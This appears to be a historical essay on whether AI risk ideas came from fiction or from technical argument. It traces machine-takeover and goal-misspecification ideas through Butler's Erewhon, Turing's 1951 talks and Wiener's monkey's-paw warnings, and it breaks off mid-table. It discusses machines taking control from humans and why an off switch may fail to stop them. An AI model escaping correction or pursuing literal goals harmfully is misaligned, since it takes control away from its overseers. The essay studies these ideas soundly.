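# Whether AI risk ideas came from technical reasoning or from fiction

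## The question and what would answer it

An AI risk idea is a claim about how advanced machines could cause large-scale harm, for example by escaping human control. Mathematicians and engineers have put forward such ideas since about 1950, when electronic computers were new. By then novelists and playwrights had been telling stories about dangerous artificial beings for more than a century. Critics have noticed the resemblance and charge that science fiction has distorted what people believe about the dangers of AI. Part of that charge is historical, and historians can check it against publication dates, letters, footnotes and reading lists.

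The charge returned to the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

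The science writer Philip Ball replied in the British magazine *Prospect* that the public had been "groomed for years" to take such warnings on trust, by an industry that profits from a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines. He traces the idea of a threat from artificial beings back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and calls it "a short leap" from the play to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Ball does see other harms from AI, including job losses, disinformation, data centres' heavy use of power and possible help with bioweapons, and he complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

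### Two claims inside the charge

Ball's essay makes one claim about origins and another about bias. The first is that researchers took their AI risk ideas from stories. The second is that stories bias how people weigh the evidence, wherever the ideas came from. Either could be true without the other. A warning that began in a mathematics seminar might still frighten people mainly because they have seen *The Terminator*, and people might soberly assess a warning that someone took from a novel.

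The line from Shelley to Skynet is a history of stories. To support the claim about origins, it would also have to connect one of those stories to a person who issued a warning. Ball's remark about grooming concerns the audience instead, as does most of the popular commentary of 2026. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) speculates that people's positions on AI may depend on how deeply they have internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (2026) contains a small example of what such a bias would look like. Scott Detrow, one of the network's hosts, worried aloud about AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine and added, "friends, we saw the movie". He was chatting about films and half joking, but he treated a 1984 screenplay as a forecast when it is no evidence about drones.

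Fiction could also bias people the other way, towards complacency. Someone who hears a technical argument and thinks of Skynet may stop listening. To measure either effect, a researcher would have to compare people who have seen more and less of this fiction, or show it to some people and not to others. Studying which books an author owned would not settle the question.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) claims that tales of AI that develops a will to survive, commandeers resources and manipulates people reveal more about us than about language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. This claim depends largely on the word "tales". Some researchers present the same behaviours as the conclusions of an argument, and the dispute is over which description is right.

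Plenty of scepticism about AI risk makes no reference to fiction. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. Whether he is right does not depend on who first thought of the scenario. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Both objections are separate from the distortion charge, though they are often made alongside it.

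### Four relations between a story and an idea

Fiction can originate an idea, which then enters technical discussion from the story. It can amplify an existing idea by carrying it to people who would never have met it otherwise. It can illustrate an idea when someone who reached a conclusion by other means picks a story as a convenient example. Fiction may also have played no part, if the story and the technical argument arose separately.

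*The Terminator* shows that fiction can amplify ideas about AI risk without originating them. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012), who then headed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AI risk, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It included both novels and technical papers. A reader asked why he had left out *The Terminator*, the film most people think of first. The reply was that it had introduced no important new idea, and another comment credited it with bringing old ideas to a broader public. A more recent example of amplification is *Quatro previsões do cinema sobre apocalipses causados pela Inteligência Artificial*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, which reported Coxon's resignation as an endorsement of science fiction and then listed four films to watch.

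Four kinds of evidence help to tell these relations apart, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Dates are the easiest evidence to get, and they are most useful for ruling out influence. A story that appeared in 1966 did not give anyone an idea in 1959. The relevant date is when a person could first have read or heard the work, which is sometimes later than the date in the bibliography. For instance, Alan Turing's 1951 text was a talk that stayed out of print until after his death in 1954, so a novelist working in 1953 could hardly have read it.

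Documented reading, such as a citation, letter, memoir or interview in which the author names the book, is much better evidence, but it can still mislead. Scientists do not always cite the novels they read at fifteen, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence of independence. And an author who does cite a novel may have added it only to help readers understand an idea that was already worked out. It matters when the author first came across the story and what the author already believed at the time.

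An odd, specific, unnecessary detail that appears in two texts is also strong evidence that they are connected. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks at the wrong answers they share, because pupils who work independently will share right answers anyway. Similarly, almost anyone asked how machines might be dangerous would suggest that they could rebel, so finding that idea in two texts is very weak evidence of a connection. Later vocabulary can also make a match look closer than it was. Muehlhauser describes Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 computer novel *The Adolescence of P-1* in terms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced some 35 years after it was published. The novel may well contain the events those terms describe, but it doesn't follow that it contains Bostrom's reasons for expecting them.

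A different kind of test is to remove the story from the technical argument and check whether the premises still lead to the conclusion. If they do, the argument doesn't depend on the story. If the argument then amounts to no more than "imagine a robot that...", it does. This test shows what supports an idea now, but not how someone first thought of it. An engineer can get an idea from a film and later find a sound argument for it, in which case the idea came from fiction but no longer depends on it.

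Concluding that fiction originated an idea requires an earlier story, good evidence that the author who introduced the idea knew the story, and a similarity that goes beyond the obvious. It is harder to show that the author reached the idea independently, because that requires proof that the story did not influence them. Usually we can say only that there is no record of the author encountering the story and that they had another sufficient source. The same work may also play different roles for different ideas.

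### Image, mechanism and general claim

"Borrowed from science fiction" can mean three very different things, depending on how much someone borrowed. The least is an image, such as machines rebelling. A mechanism is more, because it includes the steps that lead to the harm. The most is a general claim that the harm will follow, or will probably follow, whenever certain conditions hold.

Two books from 1966 show the difference. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers until one of the machines takes over the planet. C. Maxwell Cade made much the same point in a work of nonfiction. In both, a computer rules the world because rivalry between great powers pushes governments to hand over decisions they would prefer to keep. But Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, also makes the general claim that any major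 nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would rise to world domination, so the others must either surrender control to machines of their own or submit to the nations that have. Readers can dispute that claim premise by premise, which they can't do with a plot, because it shows a single case and the novelist doesn't have to explain why that case should be typical.

Much criticism of AI risk targets an image from fiction and leaves the general claim unanswered. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* separates the two. It considers a "Hollywood-style war" unlikely because AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, any of which people could cut off. Yet it accepts that there is reason to worry, in theory, about a superintelligent system that might outwit its makers and pursue its own ends at their expense. That worry doesn't depend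 on robots or a war, so it remains even if both are ruled out.

The charge of distortion is therefore strongest where someone took a mechanism from a story and never checked whether it would work outside the story. Taking only an image does an argument little harm. The most serious case would be a general claim taken from fiction, but this should be rare because few storytellers state one. Those who do generally have to step outside the plot, as Butler did when he put a treatise on machines in the middle of a novel.

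### The works in order of date

The table below begins with *Frankenstein* and ends with the essay in which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence was near. About two thirds of the rows come from Muehlhauser's timeline, which he describes as incomplete. It omits Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), whose warnings date from the middle of the period.

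| Year | Work | Kind | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1818 | Mary Shelley, *Frankenstein* | Fiction | A made being turns on its maker |
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Nonfiction (satirical) | Machines succeed humans as the dominant kind |
| 1872 | Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* | Both (treatise inside a novel) | A society bans machines before they can rule |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Fiction | Manufactured workers revolt and kill humanity |
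| 1942 | Isaac Asimov, "Runaround" | Fiction | Built-in laws for robots |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | Fiction | Machines protect people to the point of ruin |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" | Nonfiction | Thinking machines outstrip us and take control |
| 1959 | I. J. Good, "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" | Nonfiction | Machines design better machines |
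| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | Nonfiction | The goal we give may not be the one we want |
| 1964 | Stanisław Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | Nonfiction | Machines that amplify intelligence |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | Nonfiction | Intelligence explosion |
| 1966 | Dennis Feltham Jones, *Colossus* | Fiction | An arms race ends in machine rule |
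| 1966 | C. Maxwell Cade, *Other Worlds Than Ours* | Nonfiction | Rival nations surrender control to machines |
| 1968 | Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Fiction | A ship's computer turns on its crew |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* | Fiction | A program spreads, improves itself and hides |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Nonfiction | Beyond superhuman intelligence, no forecast holds |

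Ball dates *R.U.R.* to 1920, when Čapek published the play, and Muehlhauser dates it to 1921, when it was first staged, in January. Good is usually credited with the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, but he had already described the process in 1959 and used the word "explosion" for it. Wiener warned about learning machines in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), ten years before his 1960 article.

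The first text in the table is fiction, though Shelley's creature is not a machine. The first text about machines is a newspaper piece, and Butler later worked its argument into his novel. After that, fiction and nonfiction alternate so closely that, judging by order alone, either could look like the source of the other. Writers sometimes argue from order alone. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a reference entry by the pseudonymous pedrochaves on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, reports that science fiction writers, including Čapek and the American magazine writer John W. Campbell, "picked up" Butler's idea. That may be true, but the entry's only evidence is that Butler came first.

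An earlier date proves little about influence because two works can share a cause without one influencing the other. Anyone in an industrial country after 1850 could watch machines take over one task after another and wonder where it would stop. But Palladium's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reports finding no popular predictions around the 1770s that technology would destroy civilisation. It finds none in the 1860s either, when trains and mass production were changing daily life in the cities, apart from a worry among intellectuals that the coal would run out. If that is right, factories and railways did not automatically produce the fear of machines, and Butler also needed Darwin, whom he names in the title of his 1863 piece. *On the Origin of Species* had appeared four years earlier, and a reader who accepted that one kind of creature gives way to another could ask whether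 machines might be next. Any later author who had read Darwin and seen a factory could ask the same question without having heard of Butler.

The two books from 1966 show even more clearly the risk of inferring influence from publication dates. *Colossus* and Cade's book appeared within months of each other, so neither author had much time to learn from the other in print. Both men lived through an arms race in which each side was building computers into its defences, and that is enough to explain the likeness unless a letter or diary turns up showing that one of them had seen the other's manuscript.

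## Machines taking control: from Samuel Butler to Alan Turing

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman who farmed sheep inland, wrote it under the name Cellarius. The letter is the earliest work in the table above to describe a machine takeover, in which machines gain control over human affairs against human wishes or without human consent.

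### Butler's letter

The letter, now available in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, begins with how quickly machines have developed. Butler compares the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. He observes that animals and plants have hardly changed in the meantime.

Butler then looks at machines as a naturalist would. They vary, and some varieties drive out others. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct. He says usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for living things, because engineers copy and improve useful designs and drop the rest.

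Butler argues that engineers are selecting machines for "self-regulating, self-acting power". Machines keep gaining more of it, and he expects that it "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". The familiar example in his day was the steam engine's governor, which closes a valve when the engine runs too fast, so nobody has to watch it. He concludes that if machines go on gaining this power at their present speed, people are making their own successors and will in time find themselves the inferior race.

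Butler's machines gain control without rebelling, because more people every day spend their lives tending them. The machines have no ambition or wants. Butler compares the people of the future to horses and dogs, and thinks the machines will probably treat them kindly, because machines need people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He ends by demanding "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible proves that people's servitude to machines has already begun.

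That last argument is a trick, because it counts both agreement and disagreement in Butler's favour. The letter has plenty of other signs that he was enjoying himself. He remarks that eating meat has added to the happiness of farm animals, and that nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". The letter is satire, but it is written as an argument, without characters or plot, so a reader can look for the false premise.

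The comparison with domestic animals is the most likely candidate. Farmers control cattle because they decide which cattle breed. Butler says people make that decision for machines, which should put people in the farmer's place. His conclusion needs a further claim, that people are in the power of anything they cannot live without, and in 1863 he does little more than assert it.

Two years later Butler argued the opposite. After returning to England, he sent *The Press* a piece called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), in which he corrected "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now described machines as extra limbs of the human body. An umbrella was an organ for keeping off rain, and a train was a boot that five hundred people could wear at once. He argued that machines were no more likely to triumph over humanity than a man's legs were to triumph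 over him.

### What the novel added

In a preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recorded that the newspaper article was the first part of the book he wrote. He developed the novel from it. The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where the authorities take away his watch. He later learns that the inhabitants destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier, after a scholar persuaded them that it would enslave them. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", reproduce the scholar's treatise.

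The treatise is much stronger than the letter. The scholar in *Erewhon* first argues that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come out of it, and would have been wrong. He concludes that machines having little or no consciousness now is poor evidence that they will never have it. Butler had also admitted in the letter that machines cannot reproduce without human help. The scholar replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system.

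The scholar also supplies the missing claim about dependence, which is the most important one for the later history: machines "serve that they may rule". People who use the best machines prosper, while those who use worse ones or stop inventing new ones suffer, so everyone has a reason to keep improving machines even if all would be better off stopping. Because each step is small and profitable, nobody notices control passing to the machines. Butler had now described how machines could take control without malice or consciousness.

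A second Erewhonian writer answers the treatise with the theory that machines are limbs, which Butler reused from "Lucubratio Ebria". He loses the argument, and the country scraps every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler's own view is less clear. Some reviewers assumed that he was ridiculing Darwin. Butler denied this in a preface to the second edition, called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and hinted that his real target was another book, which he declined to name. He therefore presented the nineteenth century's most developed argument for machine takeover as an example of bad reasoning. The argument may still be better than he thought, since the part about competition does not depend on any analogy with animals.

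### Takeover stories before 1950

Fiction about artificial beings imagined several other ways they could cause disaster. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the danger to humanity as a whole comes from the possibility that the creature will reproduce. The creature demands a mate, and Victor Frankenstein begins to make one, then tears her apart because he fears that the pair will breed "a race of devils" and threaten the human species. Like Butler, Shelley describes the fear of a stronger rival, but her rival is made of flesh, and she wrote four decades before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

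E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is much closer to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Forster later named as an influence. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. They worship it and have forgotten how it works as a whole. When it begins to fail, nobody can repair it, and they die. The Machine has no desires. Forster kept Butler's idea that people come to depend on machines but left out his idea that machines surpass people.

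Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", comes closest to the popular image of a machine revolt. A factory sells manufactured workers, who are biological rather than mechanical, as cheap labour. One of its scientists makes some of them feel more, and governments arm others as soldiers. The robots then organise and kill almost everyone. The causes Čapek gives for the revolt would apply to any exploited and armed class of workers, and have little to do with machinery.

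American magazines printed many stories about hostile machines. In Jack Williamson's less typical "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take control by obeying their instructions to keep people from harm. They forbid anything risky, which includes nearly everything people do, and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy.

By 1950 a reader could have read about machines taking control through breeding, dependence, revolt or excessive care for people. None of these writers spends much time on how a machine might come to think better than people, a question Turing had been working on since the war.

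### Turing's learning machine

Alan Turing had proved fundamental results about computation in the 1930s and broken German codes during the war. By 1951 he was at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working computers. He gave the talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's presentation. He began with the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you, and said he meant to question it.

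Most of the talk describes how to build a machine that learns. The machine has a keyboard and can type replies, but it has no hands or feet, so it converses and plays games such as chess and Go. A schoolmaster teaches it but is not allowed to know how it works inside, so that nobody can cheat by building in the answers beforehand.

The machine keeps a memory, a chronological list of everything that it and others have said and every move it has made. It also has what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times at which each occurred. Another might list patterns of stones on parts of a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks whether the result was good or bad. At first it can follow a crude rule, counting past results as votes and doing whatever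 has the most in its favour. If a pattern on the board has come up three times, and playing in the corner turned out well twice and badly once, the machine plays in the corner. Later in its education it can use the same method to find better rules for choosing.

The machine still needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Over time the machine learns to treat whatever has regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable in itself, and to avoid whatever has accompanied pain. After enough lessons, a sign of anger from the schoolmaster is enough to correct the machine, and he no longer needs to punish it.

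Finally, Turing adds a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s in equal numbers that the machine uses when making choices, so that its experiences do not wholly determine what it does. He thought this would be useful in experiments. A researcher could fix the machine's choices at ten points in its development and see how well it turned out. If each choice is between two options, a machine left to chance would make the same ten choices with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. So if fixing those choices produces a clever machine, about one in a thousand machines left to chance should do as well.

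The indexes, the keys and the tape are engineering proposals, and the idea of teaching by reward and punishment came from schools and psychology, so none of this came from fiction. Computer scientists now call learning from rewards and punishments reinforcement learning.

### From ability to control

Turing asks only at the end what would follow if such machines existed. He expects great opposition, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thinks they would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he says, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and lose what they had learned, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits".

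Turing's argument for the machine's superior ability is short but reasonable. A mathematician spends twenty years or more learning, then works for a few decades before someone else has to be taught everything he knows. A machine that learned equally well and never had to start over would eventually pull ahead. The weak premise is that it would learn equally well, which Turing tries to make plausible in the rest of the talk. He offers no measurement and no estimate of speed.

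Turing ends the talk by writing, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and adds that this would happen in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

Turing gives very little support for his "therefore". Being cleverer than someone does not put you in charge of them. To get from ability to control, he would have to show that the machines would want control, that people would hand it over, or that people would lose it without noticing. He had material for the first. A machine that comes to value whatever has gone with pleasure will have aims of its own, and someone might ask what it would do once it was clever enough to keep the schoolmaster away from the pain key. Turing does not raise this question but refers his listeners to Butler, whose scholar had argued for the other two. The reference may therefore stand in for a missing premise. Turing does not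 say which part of Butler's treatise he has in mind, so his listeners had to supply the reasoning themselves.

### The off switch, the pig and the rat

Turing's other 1951 talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", reached a different conclusion. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. It was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station, where a typical broadcast drew about 90,000 listeners. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, a history of the series, Jones (2004) notes that the speakers repeatedly assured the public that they were not building "electronic brains". Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing was the exception and defended the comparison between computers and brains.

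Turing said a thinking machine might be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" People might still keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but the experience would humble the species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. Hardly anyone would dispute that possibility in theory, but people no longer worry about it because they have lived with pigs and rats for so long without seeing them get much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

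The harm in this version is humiliation. Turing allows, at least for the sake of argument, that an off switch might work. He does not predict that machines will take control, and he does not mention *Erewhon*. People who quote the two talks as one statement make his position look more definite than it was.

### Was he joking?

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2018), in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that Turing was being ironic when he spoke of machines taking control. She compares his talks with newspaper coverage of the late 1940s, when reporters warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that humans might die out as victims of their own inventions. In her view, Turing was "a voice of sanity" who mocked both the prophets of doom and the enthusiasts, and he cited Butler's satire to signal his irony. She points out that he called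 the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", and that in 1952 he expected it would take at least 100 years for a computer to pass his test for thinking.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Proudfoot combines the two talks, so the reference to *Erewhon* seems to accompany the joke about the pig and the rat, but Turing made them in separate talks. The word "remote" comes from the longer phrase "remote but not astronomically remote", and Turing went on to say that the danger was certainly something that could give us anxiety. The hundred years is an estimate of when machines might think and has no bearing on what they would do afterwards.

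Her general picture of Turing as a tease has better support. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, told a Royal Society meeting on the 75th anniversary of his 1950 paper that he "was kidding quite a lot of the time", as Ball reports in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*. She was talking about the paper, though, not the radio talks.

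Another reading accepts that Turing was being ironic but holds that he was satirizing educated men who thought their own work too lofty for a machine. His statements over several years support this. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he predicted that the "masters" who planned the computer's work might refuse to let it take their jobs, and would defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 technical report, he listed people's unwillingness to admit any rival in intellectual power as an objection to intelligent machines, and remarked that intellectuals had more to lose. The same report contains the comparison with another animal species superseding us, three years before the broadcast and in a document that was not meant to amuse. On this reading, Turing took the prospect of intelligent machines seriously and rather looked forward to their effect on the professors,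 perhaps even hoping that they would spread power more widely.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but it does not mean Turing was sounding an alarm. He proposed no precautions, and in 1948 he dismissed the dislike of being surpassed as "purely emotional" and in no need of refutation. His friend Denis Williams remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", but he was probably serious about machines outstripping people, since he repeated the idea in several settings and gave reasons. One sentence and a reference to a novel are not enough to show how seriously he took the further idea that machines would take control.

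### Where Turing got the idea

The evidence that Turing read Butler is better than the evidence of reading in most cases in this history. Turing's mother, writing after his death, recalled that in his late teens he was particularly fond of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* and Butler's *Erewhon*, and that *Erewhon* "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing also listed "The Book of the Machines", from *Erewhon*, in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. Nicholas Furbank, who met Turing in 1948 and became one of his closest friends, published a study of Butler that same year. No comparable evidence connects Turing with Forster, Čapek or the American magazines.

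Butler and Turing also share some details. Butler promised in 1863 to "humble our pride" and compared people to horses and dogs, while Turing said that we should feel humbled and mentioned the pig and the rat. Butler joked that no machine dies in every part at once, and Turing noted that machines would not die. These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that Turing drew on Butler's 1863 letter. There is evidence that Turing read Butler's novel, but not that he read the letter. Darwin's work made comparisons with animals natural, and anyone who had replaced a burnt-out valve knew that a machine could outlast its parts.

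By 1951 Turing could have got the idea of a machine takeover without reading Butler, because newspapers had been printing it for years. In June 1949 a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, replied in *The Times* to Turing's remark about sonnets and called on "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even materialists would feel obliged to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. At least one of Turing's critics had therefore brought *Erewhon* into the argument more than a year before Turing cited it in his 1950 paper, and the closing line of his 1951 talk may have been a reply to this use of Butler.

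The verdict has to treat ability and control separately. Turing's case for superior machine ability arose from his own work on computation and learning. *Erewhon* may have stirred his interest as a boy, but his case does not depend on it. His only support for the claim that machines would then take control is a reference to *Erewhon*. Butler first made that claim in a newspaper, as a mock-serious deduction from Darwin, and then put it into the novel, through which it reached Turing and later Norbert Wiener. In the terms of the four relations, fiction amplified the idea of machine takeover but did not originate it. *Frankenstein*, "The Machine Stops" and *R.U.R.* gave the public other pictures of takeover, but no one has documented that they influenced what Turing said.

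## Machines that do what was asked and not what was meant: Norbert Wiener

Turing imagined a teacher who would correct a machine with pleasure and pain signals as it learned. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worried about machines that nobody would be able to correct in time. During the Second World War he had worked on predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it, and in 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, the book that gave the new field its name. From 1949 until his death in 1964, he warned that a machine could ruin its owners by doing exactly what they had told it to do. The underlying difficulty, which researchers now call the specification problem, is giving a machine a goal that captures what we want and not only what we said.

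Wiener usually explained this with stories about magic, so he looks like a clear case of someone who took an AI risk idea from fiction. He relied mainly on two stories.

### The broom and the paw

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy left alone in his master's house uses a spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom fills the tub and keeps going, because the boy has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and then both halves carry water. The house is flooding when the sorcerer comes home and stops them with a few words.

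In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a sergeant-major back from India shows the White family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. Mr White wishes for £200 to pay off his house. The next day a man from the factory where the Whites' son Herbert works comes to tell them that Herbert was caught in the machinery and killed. The firm denies responsibility but offers the Whites £200 in compensation. Mrs White later makes her husband wish Herbert alive again. Something knocks at the door in the night, and Mr White, who has seen the body, uses the third wish to send it away.

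The apprentice did want water, but his order had no stopping point. Mr White left out a condition so obvious that he would never have thought to state it. Jacobs also gives the paw a motive of sorts, since the holy man who enchanted it wanted to show that people who interfere with fate will regret it. A computer has no such motive, so anyone who uses the tale as a warning about computers must find another reason why a computer would get the money in a harmful way.

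### Fifteen years of the same story

Wiener was already using the story of the monkey's paw in 1949, in an essay for *The New York Times* that the paper never ran. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces part of the typescript, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

Wiener returned to Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), his popular book on cybernetics. He complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", or knowledge of what their purposes should be. He described an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in its mechanism, not the music. He thought people with that attitude would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles they were based on, and would end up like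 the father in the story. The revised edition gives the sum the father wishes for as a hundred pounds instead of two hundred, so Wiener was probably quoting from memory.

The revised edition divides decision-making machines into two types. A machine that cannot learn resembles the paw and is "completely literal-minded". A machine that can learn resembles the djinnee in the *Thousand and One Nights*, which proposes to kill the fisherman who releases it from a bottle. Such a machine need not make the decisions that people would have made. Wiener used chess to explain the technical reason. A machine with the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints can learn new tactics and will still be playing chess. But if the rules are only preferences that learning can alter, the machine may turn without warning into one that does something else entirely.

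Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, had imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would predict public behaviour and run the state. At that time Wiener feared that some people would use such a machine to control the rest, but he thought it far too crude to gain control of humanity by itself. He also applied the monkey's paw comparison to organisations without any machinery, such as government bureaus, armies and corporations, which also give bad answers to people who ask the wrong questions.

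Wiener introduced the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), alongside Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" and an example from industry. He warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold both stories at length and added a footnote on where to find Jacobs's text.

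The 1964 book also drops the division between the two types of machine, and Wiener now expects learning machines to be literal-minded too. The most likely reason for the change is Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which Wiener discusses in both 1960 and 1964. The program learned to play better, but its goal was still only to win. A machine could therefore invent new methods, as the djinnee does, while still taking its goal literally, as the paw does.

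### The argument of 1960 without the magic

Wiener gave the 1960 paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. Its main argument has three steps, none of which depends on a fairy tale.

The first step is that a program that learns can surpass its maker. Samuel's program scored each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces it would have, their mobility and the squares they commanded, each multiplied by a weight. It then played the highest-scoring move. From time to time it went back over past games and changed the weights to fit the positions that had led to wins. Wiener gives 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose one move adds 2 to command, while another adds 3 to mobility and 2 to pieces. Under the first set the moves score 20 and 13, so the program plays the first move.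 Under the second set they score 18 and 20, so it plays the other, without anyone having told it to choose differently in that position.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program was clearly better than its programmer. He later added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again once he had practised. This makes the result modest, but it is enough for Wiener's purpose, because Samuel would not have lost if he had been able to foresee everything his program would do.

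Wiener allows that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. The power to stop a machine is similarly useless to people who don't know that it needs stopping. This is a good reply to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power "at strategic moments", because somebody would have to recognise those moments.

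Wiener thought learning machines would probably help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. No one could train them on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to use war games, with rules for scoring a victory. If the rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might score a victory while sacrificing the nation. He concluded more generally that when people use a machine too fast to interrupt, whose actions they cannot undo, they should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

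That is a general claim with stated conditions, which neither Goethe nor Jacobs offers. Some of Wiener's examples meet those conditions better than others. The bottle factory is a poor example, because bottles pile up slowly and an owner who walked through his warehouse would notice them. Nuclear war fits much better, since the people in charge might have only minutes to discover the mistake and could not call back a missile.

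The paper also contains a different, weaker argument. Wiener says that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his Roman master. He concludes that as machines become more capable, the domination that Butler foresaw comes nearer. But the Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener does not explain how a machine would acquire any. The three-step argument assumes only that the machine pursues the goal it has, so it works without this one.

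### The £200 as an optimisation problem

A small calculation can supply the reason missing from the tale. Suppose the Whites ask a machine to raise money, and it can carry out any one of five plans. The figures below are invented. The third column gives the value in money of everything else the family would lose under each plan, and the last column subtracts those losses from the money raised.

| Plan | Money raised (£) | Other losses (£) | Money minus losses (£) |
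|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Herbert works overtime | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Take in a lodger | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Borrow from a moneylender | 150 | 180 | −30 |
| Herbert dies at work and the firm pays compensation | 200 | 1,000,000 | −999,800 |

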